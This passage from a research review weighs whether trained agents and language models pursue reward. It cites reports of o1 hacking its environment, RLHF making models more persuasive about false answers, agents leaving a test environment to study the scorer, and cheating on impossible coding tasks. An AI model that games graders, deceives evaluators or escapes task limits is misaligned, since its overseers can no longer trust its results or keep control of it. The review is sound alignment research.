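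Kokotajlo's main argument for score-seeking is that any other motive will sometimes reduce the agent's reward, and training will then weaken that motive. He also offers the counterargument that accurate grading may leave few or no cases where another motive conflicts with reward. A few such conflicts made a large difference in the CoinRun experiments but not in the mouse mazes, which suggests that we can't assume a fixed number is enough.

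An agent might also have several motives. Kokotajlo distinguishes agents that always weigh their goals against each other from those that pursue different goals in different contexts. If an agent always trades honesty against its score at the same rate, one objective can describe its choices. If it is honest when someone checks its work and pursues a high score otherwise, it may plan well in both contexts without a unified objective. We could write an objective that includes the switch, but with enough exceptions we could describe any collection of habits this way.

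### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward measures success. Ngo and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 model hacked its virtual environment to find hidden information it needed for a task. They also cite a 2024 study in which more training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that false answers were correct.

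These cases show that training can strengthen deception, or that a capable model may break the intended limits of a task. They are weaker evidence that the models value reward, because a model might break the same limits just to finish the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment, and the evaluator METR reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the environment's scorer worked. An agent could have reason to do this either because it wanted a high score or because it was trying to find out what the task required.

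Researchers can test a model on unrelated tasks to tell whether it has learned a narrow trick or something broader. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarizes earlier work in which models that learned one kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, also gave harmful advice or deceived people in other settings. It then tests whether good behaviour spreads in the same way.

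The OpenAI researchers used a language model to create conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas of life. They trained one model on 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data and 5% these conversations, in which it earned reward for showing the traits. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation but only ordinary data.

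The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered subjects including deception, reward hacking and health. Its scores were higher by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

In a harder test, Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the added conversations to health and tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can appear to succeed only by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400 out of 1. Training on health conversations had reduced the model's cheating, but cheating was still a serious problem.

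To check whether the conversations alone had caused the improvements, the researchers also trained another model on the same mixture of data but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven, so the improvements depended on the reward and not only on the subject matter.

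These results are good evidence against a purely narrow heuristic, such as giving cautious answers only to medical questions, but they do not establish that the model has a single objective. The researchers draw on the idea that training selects among personas, which are patterns of character the model learned from human text. If pretraining already linked honesty in medicine with honesty in programming, rewarding one may strengthen the other. An agent that learns only from experience might not have this link.

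Another result suggests the shared tendencies are limited. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on many alignment evaluations across OpenAI models. The average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107. The largest common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with about 15% to 21% expected by chance. A model that did well on one test was somewhat more likely to do well on another, but a single test was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

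The new behaviour also partly survived attempts to change it. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the comparison model and from 0.455 to 0.336 for the model rewarded for good traits. Later training on bad medical advice also changed the rewarded model less than it changed a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. But that comparison cannot show whether the rewarded traits helped, because any kind of reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change.

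### Which results from games still apply

What a language model pursues should also differ from what its reward selects for, because language models learn from similar updates and pretraining gives them more possible motives than a maze agent has. Early goals persisted in Brown and Young's mazes, which is also a reason to take a model's earlier training seriously, but we can't infer from the simple objects in those mazes which tendencies will last in a language model.

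We should expect planning and habits to coexist outside games too. Leela's network often found a winning sacrifice and then chose a safer move. A language model can likewise write a sensible plan and fail to follow it, so evidence that it can plan does not establish what controls its actions. Search outside the network corrected most of Leela's mistakes, but Leela had exact rules and a reliable way to recognise a win. An agent that manages someone's health has neither, and more search might only help it find a better way to exploit its reward.

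Other results are poor guides to future agents. For example, we can't use the amount of training variation that corrected the CoinRun agent to estimate how much a language model would need.

The absence of reward-seeking in board games provides almost no evidence about agents that know they have a grader and can interfere with it. A language-model agent with access to its own test files may meet both conditions.
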